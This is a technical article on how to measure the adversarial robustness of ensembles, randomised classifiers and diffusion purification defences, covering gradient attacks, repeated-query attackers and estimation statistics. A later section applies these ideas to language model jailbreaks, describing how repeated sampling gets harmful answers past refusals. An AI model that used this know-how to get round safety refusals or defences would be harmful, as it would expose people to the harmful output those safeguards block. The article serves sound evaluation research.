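# Measuring the adversarial robustness of ensembles and randomised classifiers

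## Ensembles, randomised classifiers and attacks on them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture's pixels and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "7". Its adversarial robustness is how well it keeps returning the right label when someone alters the picture to make it fail. For one fixed network, researchers estimate this by attacking the network and counting the pictures it still labels correctly. Many defences, however, use several networks or randomness. An ensemble combines several networks, called its members. A randomised classifier picks a member at random for each picture, or first adds random noise to the picture, so the same attack on the same picture can succeed on one try and fail on the next. This makes it less clear what to count, and researchers have proposed several measures that sometimes give different results.

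### Perturbations and the attacks that find them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why a small change can be enough. If a classifier multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can shift every pixel by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and move the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. This change grows with $n$, so it can be large for an image with thousands of pixels even when $\epsilon$ is small. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

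The norm bound limits the size of the perturbation. Under the max norm ($\ell_\infty$), it caps the change to each pixel separately; under the $\ell_2$ norm, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets each colour value change by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A robustness figure means very little without its bound. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may shift pixels by more than half the brightness range can turn every picture a uniform grey, so that no classifier can tell them apart.

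A white-box attacker has access to the network's internals, including its weights, and can calculate how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can query the network and adjust the image based on its outputs, or build the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target.

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The gradient shows, pixel by pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would make the network's answer worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, calculates it once and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

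$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the fast gradient sign method was designed to be fast, not to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead of one, recalculating the gradient at each step and pulling the perturbation back inside the norm bound whenever a step leaves it.

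Taking more steps makes the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed pictures, a defence known as adversarial training, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Under attacks with the same bound on the perturbation, its accuracy fell to 56.1% for FGSM, 50.0% for PGD with seven steps and 45.8% for PGD with twenty steps.

### Robust accuracy of a single network

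Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack found within a stated limit. What one would really like to know is the share of inputs that no permitted perturbation can break. For a network $f$ and test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_i$, that is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

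An evaluation cannot try every perturbation $\delta$, only the few that its attacks find. An input that is classified correctly under those may still be misclassified under another. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower the measurement.

Better attacks have often lowered the robust accuracy measured for a defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack: two variants of PGD, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and a black-box random search. The package counts a model as failing on an input if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers and got a lower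 robust accuracy than the original paper in 48 cases, by more than ten percentage points in 13 of them. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group released fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Another case shows how heavily measured robustness can depend on the choice of attack. For a CIFAR-10 defence whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, the four attacks, run separately, left 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% of the images correctly classified. Only 18.50% were classified correctly under all four. The third attack had no effect, since 79.28% is also the network's accuracy on unaltered images, so an evaluation that used only that attack would have made the network look completely robust.

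Croce and Hein identified a numerical reason why PGD can fail badly on a weak network. When a network gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. They divided the raw outputs of one such network by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, and PGD's estimate of its robustness became much more accurate.

Robust accuracies are therefore always open to revision. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences that lists each defence's best known robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack figure. A lower bound on the true robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof, which exists for some networks. Croce and Hein mention a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a verified lower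 bound of 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, which leaves a gap of only 0.64 percentage points. For most networks, nobody has proved a lower bound close to the accuracy measured under attack.

### Four kinds of system

Suppose three members classify a picture of a cat. The first gives "cat" a score of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05; the other two each give "cat" 0.40 and "dog" 0.60. The system's answer depends on how its designer combined the members.

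If the system averages the outputs, "cat" wins with 0.58, but if it takes a majority vote, "dog" wins by two to one. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) lists further rules, such as the median and various weighted averages. An ensemble that uses any of these rules is deterministic once built, even if training involved chance, so the same picture always gets the same answer. Its robustness can therefore be measured as if it were one large network, with the same definition of robust accuracy.

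A randomised ensemble answers each query with one member drawn at random, with fixed probabilities. With equal probabilities, the three members above would answer "dog" on two queries out of three and "cat" on the third, on average. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write this as $f_\alpha(x) = f_i(x)$ with probability $\alpha_i$, where the $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Much of the appeal is that a randomised ensemble runs only one member per query. A deterministic ensemble runs every member on every picture, and according to Dbouk and Shanbhag, recent robust ones need four to five times the computation of a single network.

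The last kind of system needs only one network. It adds random noise to the input, or resizes or crops it at random, before classifying it, so its answer too can change between runs. Croce and Hein therefore tested randomised defences over five runs and reported the mean and standard deviation. One defence had an accuracy of 84.9% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. A system whose transformation involves no randomness, such as compressing every picture with the same settings, is as deterministic as the network behind it. The smoothed classifier, which returns the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input, is a borderline case. In principle that answer is fixed for each input, but in practice the operator has to estimate it from a finite number of copies.

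### Moving target defence

Drawing a member at random is one version of a moving target defence, a strategy from computer security that keeps changing the system so that the attacker cannot be sure what to attack. In networking, for instance, computers can change their addresses so that hostile traffic goes to the wrong place. Two groups have applied the idea to classifiers, and they mean rather different things by it.

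Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, draw a member at random for each query from a small, fixed set, with three members in their experiments on MNIST and six on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, occasionally replace the members instead. In their example, a car's computer uses its idle time to make several copies of the factory network, shift the weights of each copy at random, retrain the copies and replace the previous set with them. The new networks classify road signs by majority vote, and strong disagreement among them is treated as a sign of an attack.

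Between replacements, the car runs an ordinary, deterministic voting ensemble. Its protection comes from the attacker not having the current members. In *DeepMTD*, the extended version of the work, Song, Yan and Tan (2021) found that attackers who had obtained a fixed ensemble got past it 50% to 57% of the time. They call the per-query draw a "weak form" of moving target defence, because an attacker who knows all three or six members might construct one perturbation that fools them all, whichever is drawn. The objection is fair, but unlike the car's defence, the per-query draw still prevents an attacker who has stolen every network from knowing which one will be used.

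The two designs also need different measurements. For the car, one can measure the current ensemble's robust accuracy against an attacker who has it, and separately measure how well perturbations made for an old network work on a new one. With a new draw for each query, there is no fixed classifier to attack, so the analysis has to start from how each attack affects each member.

### Fooling rate and transferability

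The usual starting point is the fooling rate, the percentage of test inputs that an attack makes a network misclassify. Sengupta and colleagues tabulated it for each member of their MNIST ensemble under FGSM attacks made against that member and against the others, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Here are the fooling rates, in per cent, for two of the members, a convolutional network (CNN) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN).

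| Member that answers | Attack made against the CNN | Attack made against the HRNN |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.37 | 25.35 |
| HRNN | 64.28 | 90.35 |

The top left entry means the CNN mislabelled 8,837 of the 10,000 test pictures. Subtracting a fooling rate from 100 gives the network's accuracy under that one attack, here 11.63%. Its robust accuracy cannot be higher than that, and may be lower if the second attack breaks pictures that the first one missed. A fooling rate gives only the share of pictures that fail and doesn't identify them.

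The other diagonal shows transferability, the tendency of a perturbation made against one network to fool another. The rates are far from symmetric. Perturbations made against the CNN fool the HRNN on nearly two pictures in three, while those made against the HRNN fool the CNN on about one in four. A randomised ensemble can gain robustness only where these off-diagonal rates are low, because otherwise the choice of member makes little difference. Sengupta and colleagues used this observation to define differential immunity, a score computed from each attack's highest and lowest fooling rates across the members.

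Transferability also depends on how the networks were trained. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one. FGSM perturbations made against the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 40.9% of pictures, while those made against the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one on only 19.6%. The adversarially trained network had a slightly lower error rate, 17.9%, on perturbations made against itself. Transferred perturbations can evidently be more effective than white-box ones when the white-box attack is as crude as FGSM, so the diagonal of a transfer table, which holds the white-box results, does not always show the worst case.

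The success of an attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues depends heavily on which network was used to compute it. Seven-step PGD computed on the network itself gave a fooling rate of 50.0%. The same attack gave 35.8% when computed on a separately trained copy, and 14.0% when computed on a copy trained only on unaltered pictures. That last figure is barely above the 12.7% of pictures that the network gets wrong with no attack. Reported transfer rates vary accordingly. Song and colleagues gave a range of 7% to 17% in 2019 and of 7% to 52% in 2021. A low transfer rate may therefore mean that two networks have different weaknesses, or only that the attack was poorly chosen.

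Liu and colleagues also report that when two networks mislabel the same perturbed image, they often give it different wrong labels. This helps a majority vote by splitting the wrong votes, but it doesn't help a randomised ensemble, which outputs the label of a single randomly chosen network.

### What the attacker knows

The usual assumption is that the attacker knows the members and the probability of drawing each one, but not the outcome of the draw. If the attacker also knew which member was about to answer, they would attack that member, and the random draw would give no protection. An attacker who knew nothing about the members would be easy to resist, but a designer can hardly count on such ignorance.

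Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, state the assumption precisely. Their attacker receives all the members, their probabilities, the input with its correct label and the norm bound, and must return a single perturbation. The system then draws a member independently of the perturbed input. For a system that adds noise, the equivalent attacker knows the noise distribution but not the sample that the next query will get.

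Sengupta and colleagues argue that someone who watches the system for long enough can infer the probabilities, which is a reason to assume that the attacker knows them. Another reason is Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which Song and colleagues invoke against defences that rely on the attacker's ignorance. Under this principle, defenders assume that the enemy knows the whole system except for the secret key. In a randomised ensemble, the random draw serves as the key, and the system makes a new draw for every query.

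The attacker must therefore choose a perturbation before knowing which member will classify the input. A perturbation that fools only one of two equally likely members works half the time, so accuracy under attack becomes an average over draws, called the expected robust accuracy.

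## What accuracy under attack means when the answer is random

Expected robust accuracy is one of several figures that could reasonably be called "accuracy under attack", and these figures can differ widely even for the same system, picture and perturbation. If a random system mislabels a perturbed picture with probability 0.3, it is right 70% of the time on a single query. An attacker who can submit the picture ten times and needs only one success will almost certainly get it, since the chance of ten correct answers in a row is $0.7^{10}$, or less than 3%. But an operator who ran the system a hundred times on that picture and returned the most common answer would almost never be wrong.

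### Four ways to count

Let $p(x, \delta)$ be the probability, over the system's draws, that it mislabels input $x$ once the attacker has added the perturbation $\delta$. For a randomised ensemble, this is the total draw probability of the members that $\delta$ fools. The attacker wants the permitted perturbation with the highest such probability, so for test input $x_j$ let

$$p_j = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} p(x_j, \delta).$$

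The expected robust accuracy over $n$ test inputs is then

$$A_{\text{expected}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (1 - p_j).$$

Dbouk and Shanbhag define the robustness of a random classifier by averaging over draws of the classifier for each perturbation, then taking the maximum over perturbations. They use this order because the attacker chooses the perturbation before the classifier is drawn.

If the attacker sees the draw, the order is reversed, and each member meets the perturbation that suits it worst. For a randomised ensemble with draw probabilities $\alpha_i$, this gives

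$$A_{\text{seen}} = \sum_i \alpha_i A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the robust accuracy of member $i$ alone.

For a majority vote, the system makes $K$ draws $r_1, \dots, r_K$ on the same input and returns the most common answer. Its accuracy is

$$A_{\text{vote}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \Pr\big[\text{the most common of } f_{r_1}(x_j+\delta), \dots, f_{r_K}(x_j+\delta) \text{ is } y_j\big].$$

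Finally, the attacker may get $k$ tries, each with a new draw. The chance of at least one success on input $x_j$ is $1 - (1 - p_j)^k$, which for $p_j = 0.3$ and $k = 10$ comes to 97%. The accuracy that remains is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (1 - p_j)^k.$$

Because the draws are independent, the attacker gains nothing by varying the perturbation between tries. Resubmitting the best one is optimal.

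These figures can differ greatly. Suppose three equally likely members all classify a picture correctly, and each has a perturbation that fools it, but no perturbation fools more than one of them.

| What is counted | Accuracy on this picture |
|---|---|
| The attacker sees which member will answer | 0% |
| The attacker gets ten tries and needs one success | 1.7% |
| One try, with the draw unknown to the attacker | 66.7% |
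| Majority vote over three random draws | 74.1% |
| Majority vote of the three members, each used once | 100% |

Seeing the random draw, or having ten tries instead of one, never hurts an attacker. A majority vote can raise or lower accuracy. Over many draws, it removes nearly all errors on inputs the system gets wrong less than half the time. But if a perturbation produces the same wrong label on 70% of draws and the right label on the rest, a single query is right 30% of the time, while a vote over many draws is almost never right.

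### Bounds on the expected error

Measuring each member separately narrows the possible range of the randomised ensemble's expected error. Let $e_i$ be the worst-case error of member $i$, the share of inputs on which some permitted perturbation makes it misclassify, and let $E = 1 - A_{\text{expected}}$ be the expected error of the ensemble.

The lower bound comes from an attacker who targets only member $i$. This attacker can fool member $i$ on a share $e_i$ of the inputs, and on those inputs the system fails with probability at least $\alpha_i$. The expected error is therefore at least $\alpha_i e_i$. This holds for every member, so the expected error is at least the largest of these products.

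For the upper bound, the worst that can happen on an input is that one perturbation fools every member that can be fooled there at all. The system then fails with the total draw probability of those members. Averaged over the inputs, that is the sum of all $\alpha_i e_i$. Hence

$$\max_i \alpha_i e_i \;\le\; E \;\le\; \sum_i \alpha_i e_i.$$

Suppose an ensemble has two equally likely members whose errors are 50% and 60%. Multiplying each error by the member's probability gives 25% and 30%, and the expected error lies between the larger product, 30%, and their sum, 55%. It is 30% if the second member is vulnerable wherever the first one is, but no perturbation fools both. It is 55% if, on every input where both members are vulnerable, one perturbation fools both.

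The upper bound is also the error when the attacker sees the draw. The distance between it and $E$ is therefore the benefit of keeping the draw secret. For two equally likely members, Dbouk and Shanbhag give this benefit exactly:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2 - s),$$

where $s$ is the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both at once. If $s$ is zero, secrecy is worth nothing.

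The upper bound also means that a randomised ensemble cannot be less robust than its weakest member. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that an ensemble that averages its members' outputs has no such guarantee, although this doesn't make averaging worse in general. If all $M$ members have the same error $e$, at least one is drawn with probability $1/M$ or more, so the expected error is at least $e/M$. More generally, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if the errors in increasing order are $e_1, \dots, e_M$, the expected error is at least the smallest of $e_1, e_2/2, \dots, e_M/M$, whatever the draw probabilities. They also prove that no tighter lower bound can be derived from the members' errors alone.

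Real ensembles fall far short of this limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained a small CIFAR-10 network adversarially and measured a robust accuracy of 41.99%, an error of about 58%. They then trained five such networks from different random starting points and drew one per query, which raised robust accuracy to 45.77%. If all five had an error of 58%, the limit would allow an expected error as low as 11.6%, or an accuracy of 88.4%. Against an attacker who saw the draw, accuracy would be about 42%. On that assumption, hiding the draw raised accuracy by about four percentage points out of a possible 46. The true gain may be smaller, since accuracies measured under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

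### Why the average is not enough

Expected robust accuracy is an average over both inputs and draws. An average fooling rate of 50% could mean that every input fails on half the draws, or that half the inputs always fail and the other half never do. Trying each input once cannot distinguish these cases. After ten tries per input, the attacker has succeeded on 99.9% of the inputs in the first case and still on only 50% in the second.

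These two cases are the extremes. For an average fooling rate $\bar p$, the share of inputs on which at least one of $k$ tries succeeds always satisfies

$$\bar p \;\le\; 1 - A_k \;\le\; 1 - (1 - \bar p)^k.$$

The right-hand side applies the formula for a single input to the average, as if all inputs were equally vulnerable. This is the most pessimistic value consistent with the average, and the true value may be much better. Finding the true value requires the individual $p_j$, or at least several draws on each input.

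The pattern across inputs matters especially for an ensemble with one weak member. A member that answers only 10% of queries adds at most 10 percentage points to the expected error, however bad it is. But if the attacker can retry, a perturbation that fools only this member has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. As the number of tries grows, the only inputs the ensemble still gets right every time are those on which no member can be fooled, and there can be no more of these than the weakest member gets right under attack by itself. A designer who adds a fragile network for variety may improve accuracy against a single try while making the system worse against an attacker who can keep trying.

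### The persistent attacker

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue against random defences in general because attackers can try repeatedly. They borrow the term "Nag Factor" from research on children who ask for the same thing until their parents give in. Their attacker resubmits the same input unchanged and needs to see only the returned label.

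Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, in which the smoothed classifier usually takes a vote over 100 noisy copies of a picture. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture through a network, shuffled the answers and divided them into groups. The most common answer in each group served as one prediction of the smoothed classifier, so each picture yielded many predictions from which to estimate the probability $p$ of a correct one. The chance of $N$ correct predictions in a row is $p^N$.

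For comparison, a deterministic version used a fixed random seed, so that every query received the same noise. Its accuracy stayed constant however many copies of a picture the attacker submitted, while the random version's fell. The random version was less robust at every number of copies tested, including the usual 100.

The mathematics behind this holds on average over pictures, not necessarily for each one. If the fixed noise happens to produce the wrong label for a picture, the deterministic version will get that picture wrong every time, while the random version would sometimes get it right. The comparison also restricts the attacker to resubmitting a single input. An attacker could instead use the same number of queries to try different perturbations, guided by the consistent feedback a deterministic classifier gives. Lucas and colleagues themselves cite evidence that randomness helps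 against query-based black-box attacks.

Lucas and colleagues also asked whether randomness protects against a white-box attacker at all. They ran PGD against random and fixed-seed versions of three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions had the same robust accuracy once the classifier used about five noisy copies of the image. For a defence that adds noise and then shifts the image towards more typical data, the results were nearly identical. They conclude that the protection comes from voting over several copies in randomised smoothing and from the deterministic clean-up in the other defence.

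The third defence, DiffPure, fits this conclusion less well. It adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fresh noise each time. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that most of the robustness remains without randomness. The 21-point loss is still substantial, but it need not mean that randomness made the pictures safer. Randomness may instead have made the attack's gradients less reliable, and DiffPure's much lower accuracy under later attacks supports this explanation.

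Randomness disrupts both gradient attacks and black-box queries, so a high score may reflect either a strong defence or a disrupted attack. Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers also test a deterministic version of any random defence. They propose a check for this version that requires no gradients, which is to pick a few directions in the space of possible perturbations and search them exhaustively on a grid. They tried it on a deterministic defence whose gradients other researchers had already found misleading. The grid search found 95% of the pictures known to be vulnerable, while one run of PGD over the same few directions found 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%.

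### Diffusion-based purification with repeated submissions

Diffusion-based purification defences such as DiffPure were designed to purify each input once and classify the result, and most evaluations likewise purified the finished adversarial image only once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) instead purified each attacked image ten times and reported the average accuracy over the ten draws and the share of images classified correctly on all ten.

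They tested DiffPure and two related defences on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of $8/255$ and up to 150 attack steps. The related defences are GDMP, which guides the purified picture to stay close to the original, and likelihood maximisation, which adjusts the picture until it fits the diffusion model well. All figures are percentage accuracies under the new attack that Wang and colleagues developed for the purpose.

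| Defence | No attack, average draw | No attack, all ten correct | Attack, average draw | Attack, all ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.98 | 76.56 | 42.54 | 22.66 |
| GDMP | 93.26 | 83.79 | 41.64 | 27.54 |
| Likelihood maximisation | 87.77 | 74.61 | 16.15 | 8.01 |

DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images falls from 91% to 77% when it must classify each image correctly on all ten tries, because the noise alone occasionally changes the label. An attacker who needs only one misclassification could get it on the affected images by resubmitting them, without computing a perturbation. A report of accuracy over ten tries should therefore include the result for unaltered inputs, so that readers can tell how much of the drop the perturbation caused.

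The table also shows how much the chance of a correct answer varies between pictures. With DiffPure, 22.66% of the attacked pictures survived all ten tries. If every picture had the same 42.54% chance of a correct answer, only about 0.02% would have. Wang and colleagues found that, depending on the defence, 32.6% to 46.3% of the pictures failed on some of the ten draws but not on all. The remaining pictures either failed on every draw or on none, as they would with a deterministic classifier.

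They also placed purification in front of networks that were already robust. One adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 60.0% on its own. With DiffPure in front, its average accuracy fell to 51.75% under the strongest of four attacks, and the share correct on all ten draws fell to 35.15%. The random defence therefore made this network less accurate under attack even when the attacker had a single try, and the loss was much larger with ten tries.

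Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, traced part of the earlier optimism to errors in how evaluators had computed gradients through the diffusion model. With corrected gradients and a single purification, they measured 48.05% accuracy under attack for DiffPure, where an earlier evaluation had reported 62.11%. They then ran a longer attack on 256 pictures and scored the same ten purified copies of each picture in two ways. With DiffPure, all ten copies were classified correctly for 17.19% of the pictures, and the majority vote was correct for 39.45%. For GDMP the figures were 7.03% and 16.8%. The majority vote cannot score lower on the same copies, because whenever all ten are correct, the majority is too.

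However, their stricter count is harsher than submitting one finished picture ten times. The attack runs for up to 100 steps, tests ten purified copies at each, and stops as soon as any copy fails, so a picture that resists to the end has gone through 1,000 draws. Wang and colleagues likewise keep the lowest robustness found over all the steps, which can lower their figures somewhat. An attacker with a copy of the model can search this way, but a perturbation that succeeded on one lucky draw may not succeed on the next ten.

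Kassis and colleagues recommend majority voting instead of averaging over draws, arguing that a few fragile samples can dominate the average. That is hard to accept as stated, because each picture in an average over 256 has a weight of 1/256. A better objection is that the average does not show how failures are distributed over the pictures. Voting also has limits. The same researchers designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels smoothly, and it left DiffPure with at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with a vote over 128 copies. That attack is bounded by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, so its result does not belong in the same column as the others.

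### Repeated samples from language models

The same question arises for language models, which usually generate text by randomly drawing one word or word fragment after another, so a model may refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on the next. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, which depends on the number of attempts just as accuracy does for a classifier.

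*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measured how large the effect can be by putting 313 harmful requests to several models, without any attack, and collecting 10,000 answers to each request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 6 to 60 times as high as when each model gave only its most probable answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. A request counts towards the 74% even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the figure describes what a very persistent user could obtain, not what a typical user would see. Repeated sampling also changed how the models ranked. A Llama model that had answered fewer harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B lost this advantage after 1,000 samples.

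More attempts also give the judge more chances to count a success by mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals. A judge that only checked for the absence of typical refusal phrases counted at least one success for every goal, while manual inspection found one for about 42% of goals. Such overcounting is expected from the formula for repeated tries. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of marking each harmless answer as harmful, the probability that it marks at least one of 100 harmless answers as harmful is 99.4%.

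An attack can also be counted as successful only if all $k$ attempts succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this rule with the usual one, under which one success in $k$ attempts is enough. For a request with a success probability of 0.3 per attempt, the usual rule gives 97% after ten attempts and the stricter rule gives 0.0006%. The usual rule suits an attacker who can discard failures. The stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, and a low value under it is not evidence that the model is safe.

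Drawing 10,000 samples per request takes a lot of compute, so researchers also extrapolate from smaller samples. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that success probabilities vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The share of requests that withstand $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly like $N^{-a}$, far more slowly than if every request had the same success probability. When $a = b = 1$, all success probabilities are equally common and the share is exactly $1/(N+1)$. The average success rate is 50% in this case, and 9.1% of requests withstand ten attempts, compared with 0.1% if every request had a success probability of 50%. Extrapolating from a few attempts to many therefore depends on the distribution's shape near zero,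 where small samples are least informative.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) adds up the probabilities of harmful continuations directly instead of sampling. The full sum is infeasible to compute, so the method approximates it over a limited tree of the most probable continuations. The result is similar to $p_j$, and it can differ widely between two models even if both refuse the request in their most probable answer.

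Publications count attack successes in different ways, so their success rates are often not comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on such mismatched comparisons. An example is comparing a success rate from one attempt per request with a rate from the best of 100 attempts.

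### How many inputs and draws an estimate needs

Suppose that the attack is finished and there is one perturbation for each of $n$ test inputs. Testing each with a single fresh draw gives an estimate of the average accuracy with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 percentage points with 256 inputs, ±4 with 512 and ±1 with 10,000. Kassis and colleagues rightly treat a 1.17-point difference between two attacks in their results as insignificant, pointing out that it amounts to three images out of 256.

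With $m$ draws on each input, the variance of the estimate becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_j) + \frac{\text{mean of } p_j(1-p_j)}{m}\right],$$

where $p_j$ now refers to the perturbation that the attack found. More draws shrink only the second term. If half the inputs always fail and half never do, that term is zero, and a thousand draws per input are no better than one. If every input fails half the time, ten draws per input reduce the standard error for 256 inputs from 3.1 points to 1.0. For a given budget of queries, it is therefore better to test more inputs than to repeat the same ones, provided that one wants only the average and that new inputs cost no more than new draws. The second condition often fails, because each new input needs its own attack.

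Kassis and colleagues call evaluation with a single purification statistically invalid. It is invalid for estimating the probability of failure for a particular picture, but one fresh draw for each of many pictures gives an unbiased estimate of the average accuracy against the attack. The draws must be fresh. If the evaluator selects a perturbation because it succeeded on certain draws and then counts those same draws, the estimate is too low.

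For a randomised ensemble, the evaluator can calculate the probability of failure on a perturbed input without sampling, by running every member on it and adding up the draw probabilities of those that fail. Dbouk and Shanbhag compute their accuracies this way, so the only sampling error comes from the choice of test inputs. This method does not work for systems that add continuous noise.

Repeated tries demand more data. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving $M$ tries exists only if the evaluator makes at least $M$ draws on the input. If $s$ out of $N$ draws were successful attacks, the estimate is

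$$\binom{N-M}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $M$ draws that contain no success. With 2 successes in 20 draws, the estimated chance of surviving ten tries is 23.7%. The more obvious calculation, $(1 - 2/20)^{10}$, gives 34.9% and is too high on average. The bias is worst for a single draw, where the calculation can return only 0 or 1. For an input with $p = 0.3$ it then averages 70%, although the true chance of surviving ten tries is 2.8%.

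An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. By the variance formula that Wang and colleagues derive for large $N$, an input with $p = 0.05$ needs about 750 draws to bring the standard error of its estimated ten-try survival down to 5 percentage points. An evaluator who wants only the average over hundreds of inputs can use far fewer draws on each, because the errors partly cancel. Wang and colleagues give the example of a laboratory whose face recognition system allows five attempts. In their experiments, estimates from one draw badly understated the risk of five attempts, estimates from two draws varied widely, and the results stabilised from about five draws onwards.

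Rare failures take the most draws to detect. If an evaluator sees no failure in $m$ draws, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about $3/m$. After 10,000 harmless answers, the failure probability could still be 0.03%, and at that rate an attacker who tried 10,000 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When a single try is the right measure

The single-try figure is right when the attacker cannot know the random draw and has only one chance, for instance because a failed attempt leads to a block or an arrest. It is also right when harm is proportional to the number of successful attacks. If a filter receives a million different hostile messages, once each, the expected number that get through is a million times the average error, whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated on a few kinds of message.

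Single-attempt accuracy is the wrong measure when attackers can easily retry and need only one success. Lucas and colleagues consider this threat, including groups of attackers who resubmit the same input. A limit of five attempts per account offers little protection if a hundred accounts can submit the same picture. Kassis and colleagues add that services such as spam filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so there is no natural limit on the number of attempts, $k$. Where a limit exists, it is the obvious value of $k$ to report.

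All of this assumes a new draw for every query, but some moving target defences keep one member in place for a while. In the earlier example, three members each have their own perturbation and no shared one. If the system draws a member in the morning and uses it all day, an attacker who resubmits one perturbation that day succeeds with probability 1/3, no matter how often they try. An attacker who submits the three perturbations in turn is certain to succeed by the third query. With a new draw for every query, either attacker would have a 70% chance of succeeding within three queries.

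## Why standard attacks overstate the accuracy of a randomised ensemble

The robust accuracy measured for a randomised ensemble is only as reliable as the attack, as with a single network. The usual attack on these ensembles can overstate accuracy by 20 percentage points and can miss failures that a simple attack on one member would find.

### The averaged-gradient attack

If a system picks a member at random for each query, a gradient computed on one draw may be useless on the next. The standard remedy is to follow the gradient of the loss averaged over the draws. Athalye and co-authors used this method to break several random defences in 2018, under the name expectation over transformation. When a system adds noise, the attacker has to estimate the average from a sample of draws. For a randomised ensemble, the attacker can calculate it exactly, and each step of PGD then follows

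$$g = \sum_i \alpha_i \,\nabla_x L(f_i(x+\delta), y).$$

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out where this direction leads when the members are linear. Suppose there are two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and member $i$ answers $+1$ when $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ is positive. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the averaged gradient is

$$g = -y \sum_i \alpha_i \lambda_i w_i,$$

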